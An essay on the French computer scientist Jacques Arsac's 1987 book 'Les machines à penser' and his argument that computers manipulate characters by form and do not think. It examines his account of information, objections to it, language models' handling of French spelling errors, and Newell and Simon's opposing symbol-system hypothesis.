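# Jacques Arsac's "Les machines à penser" and the argument that computers process symbols without thinking

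## Jacques Arsac, the 1987 book and the sources for its argument

Jacques Arsac (1929–2014) was one of the founders of computer science in France. He held that a computer rearranges characters according to rules and never works with their meaning, whereas a person thinks about ideas, so he called the phrase "thinking machines" an abuse of language. He made this argument in *Les machines à penser: des ordinateurs et des hommes* ("Thinking machines: of computers and men"), which the Paris publisher Seuil published in 1987.

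### From radio astronomy to a new science

Arsac came to computers from physics. According to the Académie des sciences notice *Jacques Arsac*, he entered the École normale supérieure in 1948, took his doctorate in 1955 and studied how a network of antennas forms an image of an object in the sky. In *De l'ordinateur à l'informatique* (1995), a lecture he prepared for the University of Fribourg, Arsac recalled that formal theory did not attract him much and that he was not meticulous enough to be a good observer, which left him the calculations.

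In 1956 Arsac took a programming course for the IBM 650, and he and a colleague, Bernard Vauquois, began trying to persuade the Paris Observatory to buy a computer. In 1959 the observatory bought a second-hand 650, whose rotating drum memory held 2,000 words. Arsac set up and directed the computing centre that housed it at Meudon, outside Paris.

The two men explained the machine to astronomers by comparing it to something the astronomers already knew, a room at the Institut d'Astrophysique in Paris where about twenty women did calculations on desk machines, following written instructions. Malherbe (2023), in *Soixante ans d'informatique scientifique à l'Observatoire de Paris*, quotes Arsac's memory of such an instruction sheet. The worker multiplied column 1 by column 2 and added column 3. If column 4 was not zero, she divided by it and wrote the result in column 5; otherwise she copied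 column 2 into column 5. Arsac wrote that it was a short step from there to a program. The instructions contained no reference to stars, and a clerk could fill in column 5 correctly without knowing whether the figures were distances or temperatures, although she could have asked.

In 1964 René de Possel brought Arsac to the Institut de Programmation, which de Possel had just created at the Paris Faculty of Sciences to train programmers. Arsac took the chair of programming in 1965 and became director in 1967. The computer scientist Maurice Nivat, an admirer, wrote in his obituary *Jacques Arsac, astronome et informaticien* (2014) that Arsac was the soul of the place and did everything because everything remained to be done.

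The Institut de Programmation (1973) recalled on its tenth anniversary that informatique, the French word for computer science, still had to prove its independence as a discipline when the institute opened. Many scientists saw the computer as a technical tool with nothing behind it but mathematics. In 1968, at an IBM seminar in the Netherlands, the American computer scientist Alan Perlis gave Arsac a paper arguing that computer science could not be the science of computers, because there is no science of an instrument. Astronomy, for example, is not the science of telescopes. Perlis argued that computer science could not be the science of calculation either, because that already existed as mathematics. He did not say what computer science was. Arsac's own answer, which took shape around 1970, was that informatique is the science of processing information taken as the formal carrier of knowledge.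 In the 1995 lecture he based his distinction between machines and people on the same idea.

Arsac considered informatique a science and spent years trying to get schools to teach it as one. In *Le mariage du siècle*, Baudé (2019) prints extracts from a round table in Paris in November 1980 where Arsac argued for this against Jacques Hebenstreit. Hebenstreit was a promoter of an experiment that had brought computers into 58 lycées (upper secondary schools) as an aid to existing subjects, and he wanted to continue this approach for the time being. He said that countries that had rushed to teach computing as a separate subject had mass-produced "Fortran idiots", after the programming language of the day. Arsac thought that people risked becoming victims of the technique unless they understood its basic mechanisms.

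The ministry agreed to try an optional course. By Arsac's count, it grew from 12 lycées to 600, with more than 60,000 pupils, before the government dropped it. Arsac dates that decision to 1990, while Baudé says the course was abolished twice, in 1992 and 1998. "Les machines à penser" came out in 1987, in the middle of this campaign, and that year Arsac also took up a post inspecting the lycée course.

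Arsac's Christian faith also bears on the argument. Nivat calls it "ardent and demanding" and says it stayed with him throughout his life as a man and a scientist. In his last years Arsac wrote several books on science and faith and founded an association of Christian scientists. He had also taken a postgraduate diploma in the philosophy of science in 1992, when he was already an emeritus professor.

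### What "artificial intelligence" meant in 1987

The term was new enough in French that translators were studying it. Pavel (1989), in *Néologie lexicale*, defined artificial intelligence as the study of human behaviour in order to simulate it by computer, and estimated that the field's French vocabulary had nearly doubled since 1980. The dominant approach, now called symbolic AI, was to write knowledge into a program as explicit symbols and rules. Pavel quotes the American researcher Douglas Lenat, who saw the field as defined by its view of "Man as a processor of symbols". A rival school hoped that intelligence would emerge from dense networks of simple, unintelligent units, but the products French readers were likely to hear about were expert systems.

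An expert system is a program meant to reproduce the judgement of a specialist in a narrow field. Its builders interview the specialist and write down what they learn as if-then rules, such as this one for a garage:

IF the engine does not turn AND the headlamps are dim, THEN the battery is flat.

A second part of the program, the inference engine, applies the rules. The mechanic types in what he sees, and the program stores each observation as a string of characters. It then compares the conditions of every rule with the stored strings. When it finds both "the engine does not turn" and "the headlamps are dim", it adds "the battery is flat" to the store, where this string may trigger another rule and produce a recommendation to recharge the battery. A system with hundreds of such rules can reach conclusions its builders did not foresee. But if someone replaced "the battery is flat" with "K12"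 wherever it occurs, the program would go through the same steps, though the mechanic would not know what "K12" meant.

Critics stressed this point. Farine, an education professor in Montreal, summarizes their reply in the essay *Intelligence artificielle* (1992). Even expert systems, they argue, handle only formal relations between the things they contain, not the meaning of those things, and people who have access to the meaning set up those relations. Farine places Marvin Minsky, one of the best-known American researchers in the field, on the other side. Minsky considers a machine intelligent once it carries out tasks that would count as intelligent if people did them. When critics objected that machines did not understand words, he answered that they would come to understand them through computers working in parallel and doing the job of a brain.

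Three terms recur in this dispute. Syntax is the form of expressions and the rules for combining them, and semantics is what the expressions mean. Strong AI is the American philosopher John Searle's name for the view that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, not merely imitate one. Searle attacked that view, and Hubert Dreyfus, another American philosopher, attacked the ambitions of symbolic AI.

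Arsac had encountered the gap between syntax and semantics in practice at Meudon. Astronomers there had to take their larger calculations across Paris to a bigger machine, and it was frustrating to make the trip only to find a syntax error on the second punched card. In a passage that Malherbe quotes, Arsac describes writing a program on the observatory's own computer to check the grammar of other programs, so that only grammatically correct ones made the journey. Such a checker can detect a missing bracket, but not whether the formula inside the brackets is the right one for the telescope.

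### The book

Seuil published *Les machines à penser* in 1987 in its series "Science ouverte". Judging by the titles in the Académie's list of his principal books, Arsac seems to have turned to wider questions with this one. The earlier books are all on mathematics or computing, and cover Fourier transforms, the science of informatique, structured programming and programming puzzles. The later ones are another programming manual, *La science et le sens de la vie* ("Science and the meaning of life", 1993) and *Y a-t-il une vérité hors de la science?* ("Is there a truth outside science?", 2002).

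The title is ambiguous in a way that is easy to miss in English. A *machine à écrire* is a typewriter, a machine for writing with, so *machines à penser* can mean machines that think or machines to think with. Arsac need not have been conceding that machines think.

We know the book's claims mainly from one paragraph in Farine. In it, Arsac rejects the terms "thinking machines" (*machines pensantes*) and "intelligent systems" as abuses of language. He argues that the computer manipulates characters, which AI researchers call symbols, while we reflect by means of our minds. He adds that even if man as an intelligent being were a machine, man would still not be only intelligence, since he is also capable of love, emotion, artistic creation and intuition.

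These two arguments are independent, so one can fail without the other. The first, based on the contrast between characters and reflection, is that the machine doesn't think at all. The second is that even if the machine does think, a person is more than a thinker. A reader unconvinced by the first could still accept the second. Many AI researchers were trying to build machines with intelligence, not machines capable of love, so they could accept it too.

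Builders of expert systems did use the kind of language Arsac complained about. Pavel lists names they gave to their programs and routines, including "diagnostician", "teacher", "supervisor" and "apprentice programmer", as well as demons, goblins and genies. "Expert system" was another such name, and by 1992, according to Farine, specialists had come to prefer the more modest "knowledge-based system". That change fits Arsac's objection, but Farine attributes it to the difficulties researchers had run into and does not credit any critic with it.

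It is reasonable to trust Farine's paragraph on Arsac for the two claims, but it gives almost none of the reasoning behind them. The paragraph is short and gives no page numbers, and most of the essay is about a different book, *The Emperor's New Mind* by the physicist Roger Penrose. Farine is also sympathetic to Arsac's argument, agreeing with Penrose that AI will never reach the stage of human thought.

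Gilbert Boss published a book with nearly the same title in the same year. His *Les Machines à penser* (Boss, 1987) has the subtitle *l'homme et l'ordinateur* ("man and the computer"), while Arsac's has *des ordinateurs et des hommes*. Grand-Midi published Boss's 202-page book in Zurich. A reference that gives only the title and year could be to either book, but Farine's bibliography names Arsac and Seuil, so that entry is to Arsac's.

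### The texts that carry the argument

No table of contents, publisher's summary or review from 1987 or 1988 has been found, so the order of the book's chapters and the examples Arsac used are unknown. The evidence for his reasoning has to come from other texts, which differ in what they can support.

The text closest in date to the book is "Des ordinateurs à l'informatique (1952–1972)", a paper Arsac gave at a conference on the history of French computing in Grenoble in 1988. It is in the first volume of the proceedings, and PATSTEC, the French inventory of recent scientific heritage, lists a scan on a conservation society's internal server. Nivat gives a web address for the paper in a footnote to the obituary. The passages Malherbe quotes from it are about the clerks and the early machines, and are useful for Arsac's career but don't discuss whether machines can think.

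According to a library summary of Arsac's *La Science et le sens de la vie* (1993), he held that science manipulates symbols and does not bear on things themselves. More surprisingly, this view reportedly led him to think that computers would soon outperform man. A catalogue summary is weak evidence of how he worded his thesis. But if this one is roughly right, by 1993 Arsac's refusal to say that machines think did not depend on expecting them to perform badly.

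The fullest statement in his own words is the 1995 lecture, published the following year in the proceedings of a conference in Tunisia on the teaching of informatique. Most of it is memoir. The last part is a spoof newspaper report of a trial, in which a lawyer called Maître Bafouillet (roughly, "Mr Splutter") objects to Arsac's definition of informatique, and Arsac defends himself by answering each objection. Arsac wrote both sides and admits that this format let him present the debate quickly and immodestly, but the objections are real.

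In the 1995 lecture, Arsac says that he found the name "electronic brains" unacceptable, and that the fundamental difference between the machine and himself is that it processes characters while he reflects on ideas. This is almost word for word the contrast that Farine reports from the 1987 book. In the lecture, Arsac derives the contrast from an account of information that, by his own dating, is older than the book. He may well have used that account in the book too, but Farine's paragraph does not show that he did.

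Eight years separate the two texts, and Arsac himself gave reasons for not treating the later one as a copy of anything earlier. He says he had told the story before and that the 1995 version would not be identical to the previous ones, and he leaves it to the historian to find a way through them. He also distrusted his memory. He had long imagined that he grasped very early that a new science was emerging. Then a young historian, Mounier-Kuhn, showed him the minutes of a 1965 meeting at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, on whether to create a section for informatique. Arsac had taken and signed the minutes, but had forgotten all about it. Most of those present had argued that informatique was nothing but mathematics, and the minutes recorded no comment from Arsac.

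## Information as form without fixed meaning

Arsac came to his definition of information through a difficulty that he hid from his students. In the 1960s Jean Suchard, a colleague at the Institut de Programmation, taught that a computer is above all a memory made of numbered cells, and whatever someone put in a cell was usually called "information". A cell can hold a whole number, a number with a decimal part or an instruction for the machine. In the 1995 lecture Arsac describes a programming mistake that makes the machine fetch its next instruction from a cell where the programmer had put a whole number. The machine executes the number as an instruction, with unpredictable results. The difficulty was to say whether the cell held a number or an instruction, since one can take the sine of a number but not of an instruction.

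A smaller example, which is not Arsac's, shows why neither answer works. The eight bits 01000001, read as a binary number, are 64 + 1, or 65. In ASCII, a standard code that assigns a number to each letter, they are a capital A. Nothing in the bits indicates which reading to use. A program that adds will use them as 65, and a program that prints text will print an A.

Arsac found his answer on holiday in the Haute-Loire in 1969. He had been teaching students to distinguish a cell's address from its content by comparing cells to numbered boxes in a shoe shop, which might hold men's slippers or women's moccasins. He asked himself whether information was more like the address or the content, and decided that it was a container whose content was its meaning. Nobody can tell what is in a box from the outside. The analogy is slightly misleading, because a shoebox holds a particular pair whether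 or not anyone opens it, while the eight bits don't represent 65 rather than A until someone or something uses them as one or the other.

Arsac long thought that only in computer memory could the same string of symbols have different meanings. Then, at a château in the Orne, he saw the word TIME on a sundial and took it for the English word. But the word before it was ULTIMAM, which is Latin. He took perhaps half a minute to recognise TIME as the imperative of *timeo*, "I fear", and read the inscription as "fear the last one", meaning the last hour. The four letters were the same in both readings, and another string of letters, together with Arsac's knowledge of Latin, settled their meaning.

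Part of this account probably goes back to the 1987 book. Duchâteau (2001), in the Belgian course text *Initiation à l'informatique*, has a footnote on numbers that quotes "Arsac 87" as saying that 4 doesn't mean anything and is only a marker, and that numerical information is "a container without content, a form without meaning". The likely source is "Les machines à penser", the only 1987 title among the principal books that the Académie des sciences lists. The quotation is worded more strongly than the lecture, where the container does have a content once someone interprets it. The two are compatible if interpretation happens in stages. A reader may take 01000001 as 65, but 65 refers to nothing until someone adds that it is 65 pupils or 65 kilometres.

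### Knowledge, quantity and text

Arsac defined information as the text itself, a string of letters. He argued that science deals only with the general, and that only the text is objective. He rejected the everyday sense of information, as what brings someone knowledge, as a basis for a science because it depends on the reader. He himself learned nothing from a text in Japanese, which he couldn't read, from mathematics he didn't understand, or from an elementary textbook whose contents he already knew. Historians and journalists also work with information, but only informatique deals with the letters without considering what they mean.

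This reasoning explains the words "formal carrier of knowledge" in Arsac's definition of informatique. The Académie française adopted nearly the same definition at the suggestion of Philippe Dreyfus, who had coined the word "informatique" in 1962. Dreyfus told Arsac that he regretted coining the word, but Arsac thought it was a stroke of genius.

Arsac's textbook argument proves less than he needed. An expert and a beginner can agree on what an elementary textbook means even though only the beginner learns from it, so the example shows a difference in how much they learn, not in what the text means to them. The sundial is better evidence that the letters don't fix the meaning.

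Engineers use "information" in a further sense. The historian Segal finds that in the 1920s three separate fields had scientific definitions of information that departed from the ordinary one. The American mathematician Claude Shannon published the definition that became standard in 1948. He measured how far a message narrows the possibilities, so that a message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits.

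Shannon and Arsac both set meaning aside, but Shannon's information is a quantity that depends on what else the message could have been, while Arsac's is the message itself. Arsac does not mention Shannon in the lecture, but a code he gives there can illustrate the difference. It uses 1 for single, 2 for married and 3 for widowed. In a register where half the people are married, a quarter single and a quarter widowed, an entry of 2 carries one bit in Shannon's sense and an entry of 1 or 3 carries two, for an average of 1.5. If everyone in the register is married, an entry of 2 carries no bits, because the reader could have predicted it. In Arsac's sense, an entry of 2 is the same information in both registers, namely the character "2".

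### From knowledge to characters and back

Arsac describes all work in informatique as three steps. Someone represents what they know as a string of characters. A machine, or a person following rules, then transforms the string according to its form alone. Finally, someone interprets the resulting string in a context they know from how the work was set up.

Duchâteau has a good test for the middle step. A friend who reads Portuguese but no French is given instructions in Portuguese for conjugating a French verb. He must copy the word, erase its last two letters, write "je" and a space, and then write the shortened word with an "e" on the end. Given *porter*, to carry, he produces *je porte* without knowing that he is conjugating anything. Given *aimer*, to love, he produces *je aime*, where French requires *j'aime*. Given *cerisier*, the noun for cherry tree, he produces *je cerisie*. The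 instructions then need a rule about vowels, another about the letter h, and a list of permitted verbs.

Choosing the form, the step before this, can also go wrong. Arsac insisted that the form must imply the knowledge it represents and allow no other interpretation, and the marital status code shows how easily a form allows too much. Suppose, to use an example that isn't Arsac's, that a program averages the codes of a single person and a widowed one. It adds 1 and 3, divides by 2 and gets 2, the code for "married". The arithmetic is correct, but marital statuses can't be averaged, and nothing in the digits prevents the attempt. If the clerk had numbered married people 1 and single people 2, the same two people would have averaged 2.5, which doesn't correspond to any status. Counting the entries for each status, by contrast, gives the same totals under any numbering.

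Arsac says he noticed only in May 1995 that the last step had difficulties of its own. Opinion polls before the French presidential election seemed to have been wrong, and people blamed the pollsters or the method. Arsac thinks they had forgotten one of the polls' results, the number of undecided voters. The polls were consistent with a range of outcomes, depending on which way those voters leaned, and the actual vote fell within that range.

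Arsac's wording is inconsistent on whether only people interpret, since in the memory cell example he writes that the computer "will interpret" the whole number as an instruction. Bachimont (1993), in *Nature, Culture et Artefacture*, sets out a theory in which computers do interpret expressions, and the meaning of an expression is the result of carrying out the operations in it. A function applied to "1+2" behaves as if applied to 3, so for that program "1+2" stands for 3. Bachimont rejects the theory as an account of human knowledge and holds that a program's symbols have the meanings its users give them. Arsac could accept the example and still say that the machine has only exchanged one string for another, since on the 1987 wording 3 is itself a form without meaning. The theory does give programs a kind of internal reference, but it is harder to see how it would connect the 2 in the register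 to a wedding.

### The lawyer's objections

Much of the fictional trial in the 1995 lecture is an attack on these three steps. Maître Bafouillet starts by calling them impossible, arguing that computers are in wide use and so can't be ignoring the meaning of their data. Arsac answers that people who count ballots ignore the candidates' parties and ideas, and nobody thinks the result any less valid. This is a good answer for the tally itself. Deciding whether a scribbled-on ballot is a vote for anyone takes more judgement, but in Arsac's scheme that belongs to representation, before the counting starts. Arsac also uses the example to claim that formal processing is older than computers, and this claim distinguishes his thesis from an earlier one by Peter Lucas.

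Bafouillet then says that the scheme describes ordinary communication, in which a writer puts ideas into letters and a reader turns the letters back into ideas. Arsac replies that in communication nobody processes the letters. The reader gets the ones the writer wrote, whereas a computer performs calculations on them that are usually too complex to do without a machine. Today's phones do many calculations to compress and encrypt a message, but the recipient is meant to get the original back, so the distinction still holds if "processing" means producing a new text.

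A harder objection is that the scheme fits every science. A physicist observes phenomena, represents them in a formal theory, calculates without regard to the physical meaning of the terms, and interprets the result. Arsac held a similar view himself. According to the library summary of his 1993 book, he believed that science as a whole manipulates symbols. In the lecture he accepts this account of how physicists calculate, but argues that representing phenomena in a theory differs from encoding information for a computer. Suppose someone rubs a glass rod with a cat's skin and sees it attract scraps of paper. Proposing that the rubbing has torn electrified particles off the rod is a different kind of act from writing 1 for single and 2 for married. Once the physicist has the theory, physics and computing do coincide, and Arsac thinks this is why computers are so useful to physics.

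Bafouillet also complains that examples prove nothing. Arsac admits this, and says he generalised from many cases and then laid down the result as a principle, as the French physicist Sadi Carnot did in thermodynamics. The comparison is riskier than he seems to realise. Carnot's principle limits how efficient a heat engine can be, so an engine that beat the limit would refute it. Arsac's principle describes how a computer works, and it doesn't obviously rule out any particular result.

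It does seem to rule something out in Arsac's answer to another objection. Bafouillet argues that form is only one aspect of the data, so anyone who drops the meaning at the input has less than they started with and can't recover it later, because "you will not get more out of less". Arsac recognises the point from a 1974 book by J. Kuntzman on computing in mathematics teaching, and he accepts it. He says it doesn't contradict his thesis because it is exactly what we observe. A word processor's spelling checker can correct *éléfan*, a misspelling of *éléphant*, because the mistake is one of form. It can't correct *le mâle s'enfuit impuissant*, "the male flees, powerless", when the writer meant *le mal*, "evil".

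### The spelling checker and language models

That was a fair description of the spelling checkers of the time. As Duchâteau explains, such a program is essentially a very long list of acceptable words, and it flags any string not on it, so it rejects *éléfan* but accepts *mâle*. It also compares strings to produce its suggestions. When Duchâteau typed *desborder*, a misspelling of *déborder* (to overflow), his word processor suggested *dessouder* (to unsolder) and *destroyer*.

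A language model does more with the same kind of material. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts well which piece of text comes next in an enormous collection of writing. Suppose someone asks it to correct *le bien triomphe et le mâle s'enfuit impuissant*, "good triumphs and the male flees, powerless". Because *le bien* and *le mal* often occur near each other in the training text, the model gives *mal* a much higher probability than *mâle* after *le bien triomphe et le*. It will therefore probably make the correction, without needing a rule about good and evil. If the sentence had opened with a lioness chasing off a rival, *mâle* would have been the more probable word. Words enter the model as code numbers, and if someone had shuffled those numbers before training, the model could have learned the same pattern of choices among the new ones.

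Published tests bear on Arsac's pair only indirectly. *COLE* (2025), a set of French language tests, includes one on grammatical judgement in which many leading models were near perfect and several scored 100%. These models go well beyond the checker Arsac had in mind, since a word list cannot detect agreement errors between correctly spelled words. *COLE* cautions that the test sentences come from the internet, and that the scores may reflect familiarity with common online patterns more than a full grasp of the rules. But the mistake in *le mâle s'enfuit impuissant* is in the meaning rather than the grammar, so two other *COLE* results are more relevant. The best models scored above 95% both on judging whether a text is favourable or unfavourable and on recognising paraphrases.

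Current models do worse on harder sentences. For *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, including French, that depend on points of grammar English lacks. They kept the sentences that were hardest for current models, and each model had to judge whether a sentence was correct. The best of 53 models scored 0.36, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The models mostly erred by accepting incorrect sentences, as the old checker did with *mâle*. The score covers the whole set of languages, and because the linguists chose sentences that defeat models, it is weak evidence of how often a model misses an everyday mistake.

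In both of those studies, models judge sentences. Correcting them is a separate skill. *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025) compared 17 small models on this task. On one set of texts, the best of them, Gemma 9B, raised the score from LanguageTool, an automatic checker, from 0.851 to 0.970. That is a large improvement, but the checker can only count errors it can detect. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined newer and larger models and found that the models' patterns of correction across error types were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.947. One would expect this if the models had picked up the same regularities from similar text, but the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

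Regularities can also mislead. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) tested words that are spelled alike in two languages, such as *pain*, which means "bread" in French. With French, German and Spanish words, LLaMA 3.1 recognised the word's language but took its meaning from an English sentence in 47.53% of cases. This error resembles Arsac's first reading of TIME in the sundial example. LLaMA 3.1 dates from 2024 and newer models are much stronger, so the figure does not indicate current performance.

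Arsac was wrong about *mâle* if he meant that no program working on form alone could ever correct it. Shannon's theory contains an exact version of the maxim he accepted, that processing a message can't increase the information it carries about its source. But a language model has more to work with than one misspelled word. It also has the rest of the passage and what training extracted from a vast number of other passages, in which people who meant evil mostly wrote *mal*. The strings around the misspelled word carry traces of the meaning it lost, just as ULTIMAM was there to correct the reading of TIME.

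The maxim holds where there are no traces. Given only *le mâle s'enfuit impuissant*, a model can estimate which word is more usual but can't determine what the writer had in mind. A human proofreader would do no better, especially since *impuissant* also means "impotent" and the sentence makes sense. Similarly, someone who finds a lone 2 in a register can't recover "married" from it without the key.

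Arsac's claim about how computers work still holds, since every step in a language model is arithmetic on numbers that stand for pieces of text. But the claim no longer lets us predict which errors a computer will miss, as he used it to do with the spelling checker. Duchâteau was more careful. He put translation, summarising and spelling correction among the tasks that are difficult or impossible to reduce to form, but he called the division partly arbitrary, since detecting spelling mistakes could belong in either group depending on whether it includes subtle errors of grammar. He also thought the boundary could shift, because the whole effort of informatique goes into moving tasks across it. He expected programmers to do this by writing better instructions for the Portuguese friend, but most of a language model's instructions came from training rather than from a programmer.

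## From formal processing to the claim that machines do not think

A description of how computers work does not by itself show that they don't think. In the 1995 lecture, Arsac moves from the description to that conclusion with a single contrast between the machine and himself: "pendant qu'elle traite des caractères, je réfléchis à des idées" ("while it processes characters, I reflect on ideas"). He had explained himself at more length in *A propos de l'informatique* (1983), an article for the Catholic review *Communio*. Published four years before "Les machines à penser", the article already contains the three-step scheme and the idea of information as a container.

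Neither text sets the argument out in numbered steps. One can reconstruct it like this:

1. A computer processes strings by their form alone.
2. The form of a string does not fix its meaning.
3. To think is to work with meanings.
4. So a computer does not think.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a machine might work with meanings by processing forms, much as someone using an abacus works with numbers by moving beads. Arsac needs the further premise that processing by form alone is never a way of working with meaning, and he has to support it with the claim that form doesn't fix meaning. He came close to stating this premise in 1983, when he wrote that there is no meaning in a machine.

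In *Communio*, Arsac described his claim that machines do not think as a thesis that many of his colleagues shared, though not all, rather than a scientific truth established by logic.

### What people do when they think

Arsac explained what it is to work with ideas by comparing two ways of translating. A conference interpreter hears English words that call up an image, then expresses that image in French, often before the speaker has finished. At school Arsac had learned to translate Latin differently. He looked for a word whose ending could belong to a main verb, noted whether it was singular or plural, and then looked for a word whose ending could make it the subject. Once he had the structure of the sentence, he replaced each word with one from the dictionary. He counted this as processing strings of characters. The method preserves tenses and plurals but can produce nonsense, which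 he said an interpreter never utters. He doubted that the Romans had to parse each other's sentences to understand them.

In the 1983 article, Arsac says he is convinced that the human brain works mainly by meaning and is badly equipped, or badly trained, for purely formal work. Vote counting and numerical calculation therefore suit machines better. People and computers can compete at tasks that can be done either by meaning or by formal processing, and people sometimes win because meaning lets them take a shortcut through the combinations. He says that tasks that can be done only through meaning, "if any exist", can't be mechanised. His argument therefore doesn't depend on finding a task that computers can't do.

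The Latin lesson also poses a problem for Arsac's argument. A pupil sorting word endings is doing what he says a computer does, yet nobody would say the pupil has stopped thinking. Arsac could reply that the pupil knows the words are about something and will notice if the translation is absurd. This is reasonable, but it makes thinking depend on knowledge and abilities that accompany the formal work, and a machine might have those too.

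### "Electronic brain" and "artificial intelligence"

In the lecture Arsac rejects the name "electronic brain" because he does not believe that he is a machine. In 1983 he gave other reasons. The name had been common in the 1960s and had faded as people got used to computers, since any lycée pupil who used one soon found the machine rather stupid. Teachers had to correct that impression too, because the machine was neither stupid nor intelligent. But the name kept coming back. In June 1982 a headline in the *Nouvel Observateur* announced that France was inventing the world's new brain. A television journalist conceded that existing computers weren't brains, mainly because the largest had only 100,000 active components, but he thought a computer with 10 billion would be one.

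Arsac answered that a computer does nothing until someone gives it a program, and that any new ability it acquired would come from people. He was right to reject the number of components as evidence of thinking, since single processors passed 10 billion transistors years ago and this did not settle whether they think. His own reason is weaker, because an ability can come from someone else and still be real, as when a pupil learns Latin from a teacher.

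Arsac also thought that artificial intelligence was very badly named ("de façon fort mauvaise"). He described the field as the search for satisfactory formal methods for problems that people had always solved through meaning. He said the name included "intelligence" because someone who saw only the results could believe the machine had it. He objected to judging a process by its product. Even chess barely counted as intelligence for him, "if intelligence is the place of meaning", because the game is purely a matter of combinations. On that definition, a program that beat every human player would give him no reason to change his view.

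French philosophers had made similar complaints. La Vie des idées (2025) recalls that Gilbert Simondon criticised treating machines as doubles of man, with a soul and a separate existence. About twenty years later Georges Canguilhem, who had supervised Simondon's thesis, objected in a lecture to expressions such as "conscious machine" and "artificial brain". Arsac cites neither in his article or his lecture.

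The computer scientist Max Dauchet also dislikes the name "artificial intelligence", but he objects to "artificial" rather than "intelligence". In *Une seconde révolution*, Dauchet (2023) proposes "machine intelligence" instead. He points out that nobody spoke of artificial flight when the aeroplane appeared, because people had never claimed to be superior at flying and knew that flight obeys the laws of physics. He thinks intelligence, which he defines as organisation for solving problems, follows universal laws of information, whether the material is organic or mineral. Even so, he leaves questions about the end of life to people, because our own life and death are at stake.

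The comparison with flight works if thinking is defined by what it achieves. An aeroplane that stays in the air is flying, however little it resembles a bird. In their draft chapter in *IA, quo vadis ?*, Andler and Khamassi (2025) use a distinction from chemistry to separate two aims that AI researchers have had since the beginning. A synthetic substance is made artificially but has the same composition as the natural one, while an *Ersatz*, or substitute, has some of the same useful properties but a different composition. Researchers may want synthetic intelligence, the same thing that people have, or only a substitute that can do the tasks. Arsac's argument is aimed at synthetic intelligence. Under Dauchet's definition, the distinction doesn't matter, since anything organised to solve problems counts.

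### Whether form excludes meaning

The claim that form does not fix meaning is convincing for a string on its own, like the lone 2 in a register, but less so for a string inside a larger system. In the garage expert system, the string "K12" could replace "the battery is flat" because only the mechanic connected either string with a battery. But engineers could wire a voltmeter to the program so that it stores K12 whenever the voltage drops below a certain level, and make storing K12 switch on a charger. K12 would then have a connection with flat batteries that didn't depend on anyone reading it. Renaming it K13 throughout wouldn't change its role, because the charger would still come on at the right moment.

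Context narrows the possibilities too, as Arsac knew. His example in 1983 was the sentence *Paul ferme la porte*, which normally means "Paul closes the door". But if Paul and Virginie are out walking and Virginie faints at the sight of a car accident, *ferme* can be an adjective and *porte* a verb, and the sentence means that Paul, keeping steady, carries her. Researchers were trying to remove such ambiguities by giving programs a context, and Arsac observed that the context itself had to consist of words taken apart from their meaning. He was right, but the extra words can still make the sentence less ambiguous. Once the context includes the fainting, the second reading is much more likely.

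Arsac made a larger concession in the same article. He wrote that his scheme works only if the meaning is tied to the form so firmly that processing the form implies processing the meaning, which is why he called the scheme fragile. But whenever a computer gives someone the knowledge they wanted, the meaning must have been tied firmly enough, and the formal operations have dealt with it indirectly. Arsac could still say that the meaning exists only for the people who encode the data and read the result, but he would need a reason other than the fact that the operations are formal.

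This does not mean that the garage system thinks. A thermostat also has an internal state that depends on the world and acts on it, and few people would say that a thermostat thinks. But the garage example shows that "operates on form" and "has no connection with meaning" are different claims, and that Arsac argues only for the first.

The same reasoning also seems to apply to the brain. A nerve cell responds to the electrical and chemical signals that reach it, whatever they are about. If operating on signals by their physical properties alone rules out thought, a brain made of such cells doesn't think either. Yet in 1983 Arsac described the brain as "le lieu du sens", the place of meaning.

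Arsac's conversation with a linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology might have led him to this objection. The linguist told him that meaning doesn't exist. Arsac replied in the article that, scientifically speaking, the linguist was right in a way. A doctor doesn't find the soul at the end of a scalpel, and a computer scientist finds only electrical states in a computer's circuits, not meaning. But Arsac didn't conclude from this that people have no soul. By the same standard, inspecting the circuits can't show that a computer has no meanings.

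One can defend the brain against the objection by saying that thought appears only at a higher level of description. As Andler and Khamassi explain, supporters of symbolic AI held that studying the signals between neurons won't tell us what happens in a chess player's mind, just as dissecting the electronics won't tell us what a computer is doing. The same defence can be made for computers, though it doesn't establish that any particular computer has thoughts at that level.

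Arsac had another defence, his belief that he was not "de la nature d'une machine" (of the nature of a machine). In the lecture he says that this belief is firmly anchored in him, that he doesn't seek to impose it on anyone, and that nobody can forbid him to hold it. If a person is more than a physical mechanism, the comparison with nerve cells leaves something out. But the belief doesn't establish that computers don't think, because things of different natures can share an ability, as birds and aeroplanes both fly. His conclusion could also be true even if the belief were false, since people could be a kind of machine that thinks and computers a kind that doesn't.

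The belief seems to have mattered more as a motive. Arsac says that his account of informatique "answered another of my concerns", the name "electronic brain", so he had rejected the name before he could justify this with the contrast between characters and ideas. In the 1983 article, he openly expresses a religious fear that people would come to doubt the reality of anything science couldn't detect, beginning with meaning, and that faith in God would then become impossible. Readers who don't share his belief can still accept everything he says about strings, but they have no answer to the comparison with the brain.

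### Simon and Newell's opposite hypothesis

The American researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon started from the same fact, that computers manipulate symbols, and drew the opposite conclusion. They received the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, in 1975, and published their lecture the following year as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. In it they propose that a physical symbol system, a machine that stores, combines and changes structures made of symbols, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough system of this kind can be organised to behave intelligently. "Necessary" means that anything that behaves intelligently, people included, is such a system.

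Newell and Simon say that an expression designates an object if a system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. K12 with its voltmeter and charger would qualify, while the 2 in a paper register would not until some system used it. Arsac thought that meaning comes from a reader, whereas Newell and Simon thought it comes from what a system can do with a symbol.

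In 1995 Arsac cited Simon's part in the lecture as support, because Simon too had called the field a science. He noted that Simon saw the main purpose of computer science as describing a model of how the human mind works, but he didn't dispute that idea there. He had disputed it briefly in 1983, without naming anyone. He wrote then that some computer scientists thought the methods used on computers provided a model of natural intelligence. He considered this an acceptable working hypothesis, but only a model, and said nobody knew whether it reasonably described the underlying reality.

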